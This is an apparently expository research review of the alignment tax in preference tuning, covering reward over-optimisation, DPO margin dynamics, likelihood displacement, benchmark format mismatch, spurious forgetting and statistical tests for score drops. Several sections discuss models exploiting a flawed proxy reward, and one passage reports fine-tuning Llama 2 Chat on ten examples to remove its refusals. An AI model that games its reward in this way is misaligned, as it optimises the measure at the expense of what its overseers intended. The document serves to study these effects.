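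Random errors in the reward would not be enough to produce the peak. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores still improves quality on average. The share of each gain that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality})+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

or three quarters if the noise has a third of the variance of quality. Improvement slows, but it never reverses. Since Gao and colleagues observed a reversal, either the noise was less well behaved than this or the proxy was wrong in some systematic way that tuning could exploit.

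Gao and colleagues tuned language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the larger model did not over-optimise more. OpenAI also used one reward model for all sizes of InstructGPT, so over-optimisation does not obviously explain why the largest model lost the most on SQuADv2. But that model has 175 billion parameters, far more than the models Gao and colleagues tested.

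Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting model, the score was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. If this holds for InstructGPT, the hundredfold penalty that OpenAI tried was a reasonable test of over-optimisation, and the benchmark losses remained under it.

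### InstructGPT's longer run

Ouyang and colleagues tracked benchmark scores while training the 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO-ptx, the version with replay. They used three random seeds and trained for 512,000 episodes (each one prompt and one generated answer) instead of the usual 256,000. On DROP and SQuADv2, the model scored above GPT-3 at first and slightly below it by the end.

The training set had 31,144 prompts, so the number of passes was

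$$\frac{256{,}000}{31{,}144}\approx 8.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{512{,}000}{31{,}144}\approx 16.4$$

PPO's sixteen passes repeated only the prompts. On each pass, the language model wrote new answers and the reward model scored them. The language model could still have overfitted by learning which answers scored well on these particular prompts, but it had no fixed set of answers to memorise.

The decline could reflect overfitting to the prompts, over-optimisation or prompt mismatch, since all three would make the tax grow with training. Another 512,000-episode run on twice as many prompts would help distinguish them. If the scores held up better, repeating prompts caused at least part of the decline. Ouyang and colleagues found no benefit from training beyond 256,000 episodes and left open whether more prompts would change that.

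The run may also show whether supervised fine-tuning had already caused some of the losses. It began at PPO's actual starting model, and its early scores on both benchmarks were above GPT-3's. At this size, then, supervised fine-tuning probably had not harmed reading comprehension, and the decline came from the PPO stage. Earlier damage is therefore also a less likely explanation for the failure of the stronger KL penalty, which OpenAI tested at the same size.

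Some of the decline came before the extra training. After 256,000 episodes, the standard 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model was already slightly below GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and scored 23.9 on few-shot DROP, against GPT-3's 25.4. If the long run also used few-shot prompts, as the closeness of its scores to GPT-3's suggests, much of the loss had occurred by the halfway point.

The reward model seems to have overfitted its labelers only a little. Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers from the training groups and 69.6% on those left out. This small gap doesn't rule out errors that the labelers share, which would affect both figures equally.

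### Why the DPO margin keeps growing

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its loss has a related weakness. For a preference margin $m$, the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope is $-1/(1+e^m)$. The slope approaches zero but never reaches it, so a wider margin still lowers the loss even when the model already ranks the pair correctly and with great confidence. The loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10.

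Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculated that the margin for a single pair under idealised training grows with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about 0.69 to the margin. A related method, IPO, replaces the loss with the squared distance from a target margin, so the margin settles at the target.

Disagreement among judges would also stop the growth. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the average DPO loss is lowest at

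$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

When 5% of labels are wrong, $m^*$ is 2.94, and at that value the model predicts the judge's choice with 95% confidence. Xu and colleagues fitted one constant to training runs without label noise, and their predictions for noisy runs were then off by at most 8%.

This result averages over many noisy labels, so it applies as long as the model can't distinguish mislabelled pairs from the rest. With enough passes through a small data set, a large model can fit each pair separately. It can then widen the margin on every pair without limit, including in the wrong direction on the mislabelled ones. The model is then overfitting in the strict sense, because it improves on the training comparisons by fitting their labelling errors.

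A large margin isn't necessarily what lowers scores. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the model's loss on the routing task occurred mostly while the margin rose from 1 to 3. The margin later reached about 7, by which point each token of a rejected answer had become on average about a million times less probable.

### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss compares two answers and puts no direct constraint on any others. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 work on over-optimisation, illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers. The data contain one judgement that the first answer is better than the second and one that it is worse. The loss is then lowest whenever the first two are equally probable. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% satisfy this, but so does giving 100% to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

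In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study a common form of the problem, which they call likelihood displacement. The loss improves, but the chosen answer becomes less probable and other answers become more probable. They call the displacement benign if those other answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Displacement tends to occur when the chosen and rejected answers are similar in the model's internal representation. A simplified example with the answers "No", "Never" and "Yes" shows why. The answers are placed on a line by how positive they are, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The model's internal state is a single number. When that number rises by one, each answer's logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) changes by the answer's position on the line.

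If the model is now trained to prefer "No" to "Never", raising the number achieves this, because each unit lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by only 1. But each unit also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", raising the number by two units leaves "No" at 24% and "Yes" at 76%. "No" was 8.5 times as probable as "Never" and is now 63 times as probable, so the training has worked by the measure that DPO uses, even though the model's most likely answer is now the opposite of what the judge wanted.

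Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on one prompt with single-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs, some of which ranked one refusal of an unsafe request above another, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar representations prevented most of this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Displacement also occurred with IPO in the one-word experiments, so a finite target margin did not prevent it.

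The squeezing effect has a different cause. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* credits Ren and Sutherland with finding that the push against rejected answers dominates DPO's gradient and concentrates probability on whichever token is already most likely. They demonstrated this one token at a time on Pythia and Qwen models.

A chosen and a rejected answer usually diverge after a few words, after which some positions occur only in the rejected answer. At such a position, the update lowers the probability of the rejected token without raising that of a chosen one. Suppose three answers have independent logits, and the model gives "Yes" 60%, "No" 39% and "Never" 1%, with "Never" as the rejected token. A gradient step to reduce the log-probability of "Never" lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. With a large step, the logits change by +1.2 for "Yes", +0.78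 for "No" and −1.98 for "Never".

| Answer | Displacement, before | After | Squeezing, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 24% | 39% | 30% |
| Never | 10% | 0.4% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Yes | 5% | 76% | 60% | 70% |

"Yes" gained ten percentage points of probability. "Never" started with only one, so nearly all of the gain came from "No", which the update did not target. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that process both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns a low probability. The loss on a preference pair with an easy negative is small, but the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient can remain disproportionately large. Such pairs become more common as training continues.

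Squeezing and displacement should affect benchmark scores differently. OpenAI's evaluations always took the most probable token, and squeezing makes that token even more probable, so it wouldn't change the answer at that position. It would do more harm on tests that sample many attempts and check whether any succeeds. Displacement can change which answer ranks as most probable, so it could lower an ordinary score. But either effect would cause an alignment tax only if it spread from the training prompts to the benchmark's questions.

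*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues, for a related reason, that DPO is unsuitable for reasoning. Late in its DPO runs, the reward for chosen answers stopped growing while the reward for rejected ones fell sharply. Its explanation is that making a wrong answer to a mathematics problem less likely doesn't make the correct answer more likely. The claim that DPO is unsuitable for reasoning is too strong in general, since both of Olmo 3's Instruct models gained more than 12 points on competition mathematics at the DPO stage.

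### DPO runs that peak early

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO follows the same curve as reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries were better than those in the data set. As models moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

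The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and the largest was more resistant. IPO did better than DPO and showed little or no decline at the largest size, as one would expect if unlimited margins were part of the problem. Correcting the loss for answer length did not remove the decline, so a preference for long summaries does not fully explain it.

For DPO and SLiC models, accuracy at ranking pairs of answers barely predicted the quality of the models' own summaries. The same was true among IPO models of the same size. A developer who watches only preference accuracy could therefore miss the point where summary quality peaks. A fall in the probability of the chosen answers is also an unreliable warning sign, because the win rate at first improved as that probability fell and only later declined. Some decrease in that probability seems to be a normal part of successful DPO training.

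These results are all for summarisation, the task the models were being trained to do. Scores on a general benchmark might have started to fall earlier, later or not at all.

### From preference quality to task scores

Most of this evidence lacks benchmark scores. The split test and Gao's curve measure reward, the DPO curves measure a judge's preferences, and the work on displacement measures probabilities and refusals. Connecting these results to the alignment tax would require following a single run past the point where preference quality peaks and testing the model on benchmarks such as SQuADv2 at every checkpoint. If over-optimisation causes the tax, benchmark losses should appear or speed up near the peak. OpenAI tracked the benchmarks during its long run but published no gold score alongside them.

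In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), Kim and Seo changed the reward and measured the effect on other tasks. They built the reward from simple parts instead of training a reward model. One version rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only for length, at one point per hundred words. They used a strong 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard for judging the results. Its score improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps of PPO, then fell steadily while the length reward kept rising. An earlier study had found that rewarding length alone worked well, but it had stopped training after at most 400 steps.

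For open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, their full reward multiplied length by measures of variety and relevance. For questions with a definite answer, such as how many films a series has, it dropped the length term and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. With this reward, the gold score kept rising throughout training. This version also had the smallest alignment tax on SuperNI.

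So a reward that avoided over-optimisation also did less damage to other tasks, but the two results may have different causes, since rewarding length on every question also teaches a model to pad short factual answers. Kim and Seo compared different rewards but did not report how the SuperNI score changed as one model trained past its peak.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a larger DPO margin goes with worse reasoning. It reports a correlation of −0.91 for Llama 2, but between the margin and a logic score that doesn't measure accuracy. The score is how much more probability the model gave to the right continuation of a prompt than to the wrong one, averaged over three prompts. In the reported Llama 2 results, this average was negative at every setting, so the model favoured the wrong continuations overall. The paper also describes the score as "frozen"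 across the settings. A strong correlation can arise from very small changes, and the number of correct answers might not have changed at all.

The pattern doesn't carry over to Mistral 7B, where the correlation between margin and logic was +0.27. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, peaked at $\beta=0.02$. Pollanen cites this as an example of a benchmark improving while reasoning gets worse, and describes the logic scores as "strongly negative". But the paper's table gives a logic score of −0.02 at that setting, which is practically zero and better than at most other settings.

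The correlation also doesn't show what happens as one model's margin grows, because it compares 13 separate models, each trained for 200 steps with a different $\beta$. Pollanen treats a larger $\beta$ as more pressure from the preferences, but in the derivation of DPO, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger value should hold the model closer to the reference model.

One of Pollanen's experiments bears on longer training. Five models trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$ had an average logic score of +0.29. Five others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01, and averaged −0.12. Pollanen concludes that training at the higher value did lasting damage. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and no group spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the lower score just as well.

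Ordinary benchmarks show milder effects. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO that controls the strength of the learning signal, tested 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and three other benchmarks. The variant caused no consistent loss compared with the SFT models, and the effects of preference tuning differed between tasks and between the two model families. This shows that a DPO-type method can avoid a general decline. It is weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because a method designed to control the learning signal is less likely to push a model past its peak performance.

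## Answer format: when the ability is there but the test misses it

Training on the wrong prompts, or for too long on a flawed reward, can make a model's answers worse. Format mismatch lowers the scores of answers that are as good as before, because the benchmark's question format or grading method suits the pretrained model better than the tuned one.

### Questions written for a model that continues text

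Lambada tests whether a pretrained model can predict the missing last word of a passage. A chat model has learned to treat its input as a message from a user, so when given only the passage, it may comment on the story or ask what the user wants done with it. Either reply counts as wrong. Evaluators try to prevent this with a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's messages from the assistant's.

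In an early example, Askell and colleagues wrote a conversational framing for Lambada by hand. A user asks for a story, the assistant offers a draft, and the passage follows, so the missing word is part of a text the assistant is already writing. They added this framing whenever they added their alignment prompt, so the small tax they measured for the prompt on Lambada reflects both changes and could come from the framing alone.

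The layout of the passage mattered much more. The official Lambada text is in lower case, with stray spaces and split contractions, as in "that did n't stop my stomach from sinking". OpenAI prepared a tidier version with normal capitals and punctuation, and a third version uses a fill-in-the-blank format. Askell and colleagues suggested that this sensitivity to layout might be an alignment failure, but they found that the prompt did not narrow the gap between formats. Their experiments used prompting and training that imitates a prompt, so they indicate how large formatting effects can be but not whether preference tuning makes them larger.

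On TruthfulQA, Askell and colleagues tested plain language models with and without labels for the human's and the assistant's turns. The models did very slightly better without the labels, so the published results omit them for plain models but keep them for models trained to imitate the prompt. Giving each model the format that suits it departs from the strict definition of the alignment tax, which holds the prompt fixed. A fixed prompt is useful for showing what happens when a user switches models and changes nothing else, while using the best prompt for each model comes closer to comparing their abilities.

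A tuned model can also react far more strongly than its base model to the wording of a prompt. OpenAI tested the InstructGPT models on the 817 TruthfulQA questions with several prompts. With six solved questions in the prompt, the largest PPO model gave a true and informative answer 75% of the time. With an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, that figure fell to 38%, although the share of answers that were not false rose from 76% to 88%. GPT-3's share of true and informative answers fell only from 25% to 23%. The PPO model could answer most of the questions but often declined because it followed the instruction.

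### Long answers, cut-off answers and unexpected wording

Wordy answers lose F1 points at a predictable rate. If a reply of $n$ words contains all $r$ words of the reference answer, the F1 formula reduces to

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{r+n}$$

When the reference is a single number, a three-word reply such as "It was 14" halves the score. OpenAI's largest PPO model got 48% of GPT-3's score on zero-shot DROP. If GPT-3 gave bare phrases and the PPO model was right on exactly the same questions, replies of about ten words would account for the whole loss when references are three words long. Ten words isn't long for a chat model, so this explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no answer lengths for DROP to confirm it.

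Half of the demonstrations that OpenAI's contractors wrote for their own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. But a reply of 18 tokens, perhaps 14 words, would still score only 0.35 against a three-word reference.

OpenAI also cut every generated answer at the first line break. This makes sense for a pretrained model, which may finish its answer and go on to write another question. But a chat model that opens with "Here is the translation:" and then starts a new line would lose the whole translation. The zero-shot loss on SQuADv2 is about a third of GPT-3's score, which seems too large for these cuts to explain alone, since the test's answers are so short.

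Cutting off a model's output too late can also distort its score. When Askell and colleagues measured toxicity, some models finished the requested sentence and then wrote the user's next message, typically a cheerful thank-you. The automatic grader counted this message as part of the answer. On toxic prompts, the extra text lowered measured toxicity more than the alignment prompt did, so the researchers blocked the marker that opens a user's turn.

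A correct answer can also lose credit because its wording differs from the reference answer. On SQuADv2, "The passage does not say" means the same as the requested "Not in background" but shares only one word with it, so ordinary word overlap gives it an F1 of 0.29. The same can happen in translation. If the reference for one of OpenAI's sample sentences were "I am paid decently, but not extravagantly", the translation "My pay is decent but nothing extravagant" would share only the word "but" with it. BLEU would give that translation almost no credit, though most readers would accept it.

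More lenient grading introduces different errors. For the Winograd test, OpenAI checked only whether the reply contained the expected name or the name contained the reply. One item states that Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry, and asks who "she" is. The reply "Jane gave Joan candy because Joan was hungry" is right, but it contains both names, so it would match whichever one was expected. Because this rule doesn't penalize extra words, the F1 penalty for wordiness can't explain why the largest PPO model answered 15 fewer of the 104 questions correctly than GPT-3 when both had worked examples.

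Evaluators of recent models mostly no longer score answers by word overlap. But extracting the final answer from a longer reply, as the Olmo 3 team did, also depends on format, because a search pattern can miss a correct answer in an unusual place.

### Option probabilities from a model with narrower outputs

Wordiness doesn't affect a multiple-choice score if the evaluator reads the probabilities the model gives each option instead of a written answer. But preference tuning also concentrates probability on fewer replies. Bai and colleagues warned that in a rigidly formatted test, every valid answer may be far from anything an RLHF model would normally write.

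Suppose a tuned model almost always starts its reply with a full sentence. It gives the word "The" a probability of 70% and other sentence openings 29%, which leaves 1% for the four option letters: 0.4% for A, 0.3% for B, 0.2% for C and 0.1% for D. The evaluator compares only the letters and records A. But "A" is also a word that can open a sentence, which may be why it leads. The model's full reply might well be "The correct answer is B".

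Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured gender bias. The usual method gives the model an opening such as "The CEO was a" and compares the probabilities of male and female words. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain language models to continue with any gendered word, so the comparison would mostly reflect noise among continuations the models hardly ever produce. The researchers therefore began the sentence with "For work", put the gendered word before the occupation and had the model supply the occupation. The larger models of every kind then gave between 2% and 8% of their probability to the 76 occupations on the list.

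The RLHF models still scored as more biased on the reworded test, and Bai and colleagues traced this to the models' narrower outputs too. The bias score averages the logarithm of the ratio between an occupation's probability after a female word and its probability after a male word. Sharpening a model's output with a temperature $T$ below 1 multiplies such logarithms by roughly $1/T$. At a temperature of 0.6, an occupation that had been three times as probable after "lady" as after "gentleman" becomes about six times as probable. Models without RLHF, evaluated at about that temperature, had bias scores very similar to those of the RLHF models, and the biases for individual occupations were strongly correlated between the two kinds of model. Most of the apparent increase in bias therefore came from more concentrated probabilities, and the underlying associations were much the same.

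The absolute probability a model assigns to answers can fall even as the model gets better at telling good answers from bad ones. Bai and colleagues used popular and unpopular answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to compare a model trained on Python code before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the model predicted the text of both kinds of answer less well but favoured the popular answers by a wider margin. RLHF would therefore appear to impose an alignment tax if the test measured text prediction, but to bring an improvement if it measured the ability to choose between answers.

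It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary benchmarks. The sample items that Bai and colleagues print for ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA have no chat markers, yet their large RLHF models improved on all three with zero-shot prompts, perhaps because the listed options made the task clear. TriviaQA, the one test on which the large models did not improve, has open answers and accepts several wordings for each, such as "My Fair Lady" and "My Fair Lady (2010 film)". One would expect a format problem to show up there, but a real loss of factual recall would look the same in the average score.

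Changing the scoring rule can also shift every model's score. When Askell and colleagues rescored TruthfulQA by how much the question raised an answer's probability, absolute scores changed greatly, but the trend with model size changed little.

### What worked examples recover on DROP

If format mismatch lowered a score, worked examples should bring it back. Among the InstructGPT results, DROP is the clearest test of this prediction. These are the F1 scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with four solved passages in the few-shot prompt.

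| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain from examples | Below GPT-3, zero-shot | Below GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.53 | 35.27 | 7.74 | – | – |
| SFT | 15.79 | 35.85 | 20.06 | 11.74 | −0.58 |
| PPO | 13.08 | 27.78 | 14.70 | 14.45 | 7.49 |
| PPO-ptx | 15.23 | 33.34 | 18.11 | 12.30 | 1.93 |

The examples raised GPT-3's score by nearly 8 points, so they help even a model that hasn't been tuned for chat. They raised the SFT model's score by far more, which eliminated its deficit. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore not destroyed the model's ability to read a passage and work out the answer. A change in how it responds to a question without examples is enough to explain its low zero-shot score.

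The PPO model recovered only about half of its deficit. With 9,536 questions, the standard error of each score is at most about half a point, so chance can't explain the remaining 7.5 points. Format mismatch still could, if the PPO model kept to its usual style despite the examples. Otherwise the model had become worse at the task.

The training data give one reason to suspect that PPO weakened the model's use of examples. About 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came from OpenAI's own labelers. For some of these, labelers wrote an instruction with several solved cases, and OpenAI turned each into many training prompts by picking different sets of cases. The SFT model was therefore trained heavily on following patterns in its prompt. The PPO prompts all came from customers. Some included examples, but the prompts averaged 166 tokens, against 408 for the SFT prompts. Over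 256,000 episodes with fewer worked examples, the model might have lost some of its tendency to follow such patterns, which would be a form of prompt mismatch. The comparison isn't exact, because the published SFT model was not PPO's starting point.

The PPO-ptx results fit this account, since pretraining text is full of lists and repeated patterns, and scores on DROP recovered mostly with few-shot prompts. But the pretraining text could also have preserved reading ability itself, so the results don't rule out a real loss under plain PPO.

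Examples helped the PPO model much less on the other benchmarks with large losses, partly because the zero-shot prompts for two of these benchmarks already contained solved questions about the same passage.

| Benchmark | Solved questions in the zero-shot prompt | PPO below GPT-3, zero-shot | PPO below GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | No | 14.45 | 7.49 |
| French to English | No | 14.76 | 13.35 |
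| SQuADv2 | Yes, a varying number | 20.62 | 17.80 |
| QuAC | Yes, a varying number | 8.03 | 9.38 |

On SQuADv2 and QuAC, the model still scored well below GPT-3 even though most "zero-shot" prompts had shown it what an answer should look like, so not knowing the expected form can't explain much of the gap. Format also seems to explain little of the translation deficit, which shrank by only 1.4 BLEU points when the prompt included sample translations that make the required form obvious. The model might still translate more freely despite the examples, which could lower BLEU without making the translations worse. Human ratings could have settled this. Format therefore explains the SFT model's deficit on DROP and perhaps half of the PPO model's, but the evidence that it explains the deficits on the other three tests is weak.

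### Abilities that other training hides

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability comes from experiments that restore it. According to Palit and colleagues, Kotha and colleagues (2024) restored a language model's lost capabilities by changing only the prompt. Because a new prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, this recovery is hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the capabilities.

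Zheng and colleagues call a reversible drop "spurious forgetting". They think of performance as underlying knowledge plus task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. Besides the experiment with invented people, they tested Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had tuned to refuse harmful requests. They trained it for ten passes on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 100% to zero. Ten more passes, on ten refusals, brought the rate back to about 99%.

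They argue that ten examples could hardly have erased what a model learns from the 100,000 or more that safety training typically uses. That is reasonable, but the recovery alone doesn't prove it. Refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model with no safety training might also learn it from ten examples. The experiment with invented people is better evidence.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in turn, including mathematical reasoning and code completion. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded while the model trained on a different task.

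These drops can occur without a change of answer format. In the biography experiment, the old and new questions had the same layout and asked for the same kinds of fact, yet accuracy on the old ones collapsed. A quick recovery is therefore not enough to conclude that format caused the drop.

The shared shift that Palit and colleagues found can have this effect, because it favours the new answers. At the low point, their simple memory model rarely gave the correct old answer, but for most old facts it still ranked that answer above the others in its group. A test that scored only the model's top answer would have missed most of the knowledge that a multiple-choice test with options from that group would have detected.

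They then tried a repair on OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. They fine-tuned it on two kinds of new facts, random details about invented people and the manufacturers of real products, and tested its recall of old facts it had previously answered correctly. Recall of the old facts dropped in both cases, and further training restored it only with the invented people. The researchers then took the change fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its strongest direction. This restored most of the lost recall in both cases, including facts that longer training had never brought back. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The repair also lowered recall of the new facts somewhat, but the trade-off was still better than stopping training earlier.

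In the same experiment, recall of the old facts rose slightly at first, although the training data contained none of them. The format of the training documents, which state facts, made the model more likely to continue with an answer, and this helped where it already ranked the right answer above the alternatives.

None of these drops came from preference tuning, including the one in Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through RLHF. Preference tuning might hide abilities in a similar way if it pushed answers to every kind of question towards the same assistant style. A direct test would be to remove the strongest direction from a DPO update and repeat the benchmarks.

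### When a format loss is a real cost

The loss can still do harm when the ability is only hidden, because people use a model through some format, as evaluators do. For example, a company might have software that sends GPT-3 a passage and a question and stores whatever comes back before the first line break. If the company switches to a wordier model, its database will fill with unusable answers until someone rewrites the prompt, even though the new model can give a bare phrase under other conditions.

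Whether a lower score reflects a model's mistake depends on what the prompt asked for. The DROP instruction is to answer each question from the passage, with no request for a short reply. A model that answers in a full sentence has followed that instruction, and the lower F1 reflects a poor match between the test and its instruction. The SQuADv2 prompt specifies the phrase to use when there is no answer. A model that ignores it has failed to follow an instruction, and a program that relies on that phrase would fail too.

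Adding solved examples to the prompt is an easy workaround, but it can take much more compute. If each solved passage is about as long as the one in question, four of them make the prompt five times as long, and the model has to process the extra text on every query unless the system can reuse earlier computation. Leike proposed measuring a performance tax as extra compute, and by that measure a model that needs examples to match its predecessor still carries a tax. A one-line instruction to answer in as few words as possible would add almost no compute, but OpenAI reported no DROP scores with one.

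Bai and colleagues set a more demanding standard, arguing that a truly helpful model should do as well from an instruction alone as an untuned model does with examples. On TruthfulQA, their models closed a little less than half of that gap. By this standard, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, where its largest PPO model scored 13 without examples and GPT-3 scored 35 with them.

Developers now test format-following as a skill in its own right, with benchmarks such as IFEval. Olmo 3's Think models lost points on IFEval at the DPO stage, and for software that depends on exact constraints, that drop is a loss of ability, not an artefact of the test.

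## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Most alignment taxes measured since InstructGPT are a few points, and chance, the wrong baseline or a change of grader can each produce a gap of that size. An evaluator therefore has to check that a drop is real and see which answers changed before looking for the cause. Finding the cause means changing one part of the training at a time, which two DPO experiments from 2026 partly do.

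### Checking that a score really fell

A test has to compare the tuned model with the exact checkpoint that entered preference tuning. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) used the SFT checkpoint from which every DPO run began, so no earlier stage of training could contribute to the difference in scores.

One run isn't enough to measure the tax, even with the right baseline. Yuan repeated the same DPO training with eight random seeds. Losses on the routing task ranged from 17 to 45 points. On the extraction task, results ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 2.5, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

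The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. Both models answer the same questions, so only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If tuning turns $L$ answers from right to wrong and $G$ from wrong to right on a test with $N$ questions, then

$$\text{tax}=\frac{L-G}{N},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{L+G}}{N}$$

Suppose a score falls by 2 points on a test with 1,000 questions. If the model lost 60 correct answers and gained 40, the 90% confidence interval for the tax runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. If it lost 160 and gained 140, the interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, which includes zero, so the drop could be chance.

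McNemar's test makes the same comparison by treating each changed answer as a coin toss. If tuning had no overall effect, 60 or more losses among 100 changes would occur 2.8% of the time, and 160 or more among 300 about 14% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies a one-sided version of this test to models altered to run more efficiently. The test detected a 0.79% drop in accuracy that would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

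Failing to detect a drop doesn't show that there was none. To claim "no loss", an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The usual one, TOST (two one-sided tests), starts with a margin, which is the largest change the evaluator would call negligible. One test checks whether any loss is smaller than the margin, and the other checks whether any gain is. At the usual 5% level, both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The two invented results above would both pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2.

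A drop can therefore be real and still pass an equivalence test. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models' scores differ detectably between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but count as equivalent because the margin is 10 points. Most writers on the alignment tax would not ignore a loss of 4.8 points, so "equivalent" means little without the margin.

A non-significant difference doesn't establish that two methods perform equally well. *MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning over eight pairs of runs. On one task, the average difference was only 0.30 points and was not significant in an ordinary t-test. But the results varied so much between runs that the confidence interval ran from −2.04 to +2.64 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence at ±2 points.

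The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change. For a margin $m$, and an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, it is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that compressing a model typically gives a $p_d$ of 14% on MMLU. An equivalence test at ±2 points then needs 2,164 questions, and one at ±1 point needs four times as many. Preference tuning probably changes more answers than compression does, so it would need larger tests still. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had declared a margin in advance.

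### Counting the answers that changed

An average score can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model that scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first version alone was right on 9.1% of the problems, and the second alone on 8.5%.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, made such counts on about 100 sets of questions for nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training. They argue that learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another, so evaluators should report gains and losses separately.

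On multiple-choice tests, some of the changes are only lucky guesses that came or went. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. With accuracy $a_{\text{pre}}$ before training and $a_{\text{post}}$ after it, luck alone should turn this share of answers from right to wrong:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

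The first factor is the share of questions that the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, because the model lost 14% of the answers and gained 4%. The formula gives $0.2/3\times0.3=2\%$. Luck should produce just as many gains as losses, so the corrected figures are 12% and 2%, and the net loss is still 10 points. (The paper's own example with these accuracies subtracts about 4 points, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

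A tuned model probably keeps some of the original model's biases, such as a preference for option A, and so repeats many of the same guesses. If so, luck changes fewer answers than the formula assumes, and the correction subtracts some real forgetting as if it were luck.

Llama 3.1 8B's average score, corrected for guessing, rose only from 54.5% in the pretrained model to 55.1% in Meta's Instruct version, but many individual answers changed. The Instruct model lost correct answers on 10.8% of questions and gained them on 11.4%. The balance varied by subject. On questions about sports and films, the model lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%, while in mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%.

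Some of this could be noise, because Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers at random, and the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. They checked by counting only the questions on which two attempts agreed before training and two agreed after it, and the results correlated closely with the corrected figures. The pair that changed least also provides a rough estimate of the noise. INTELLECT-2, which further reinforcement learning had barely altered, went from right to wrong on 1.3% of the questions and from wrong to right on 1.4%. Smaller models may be less consistent than this one, which has 32 billion parameters, but noise is unlikely to explain most of a 10.8% loss.

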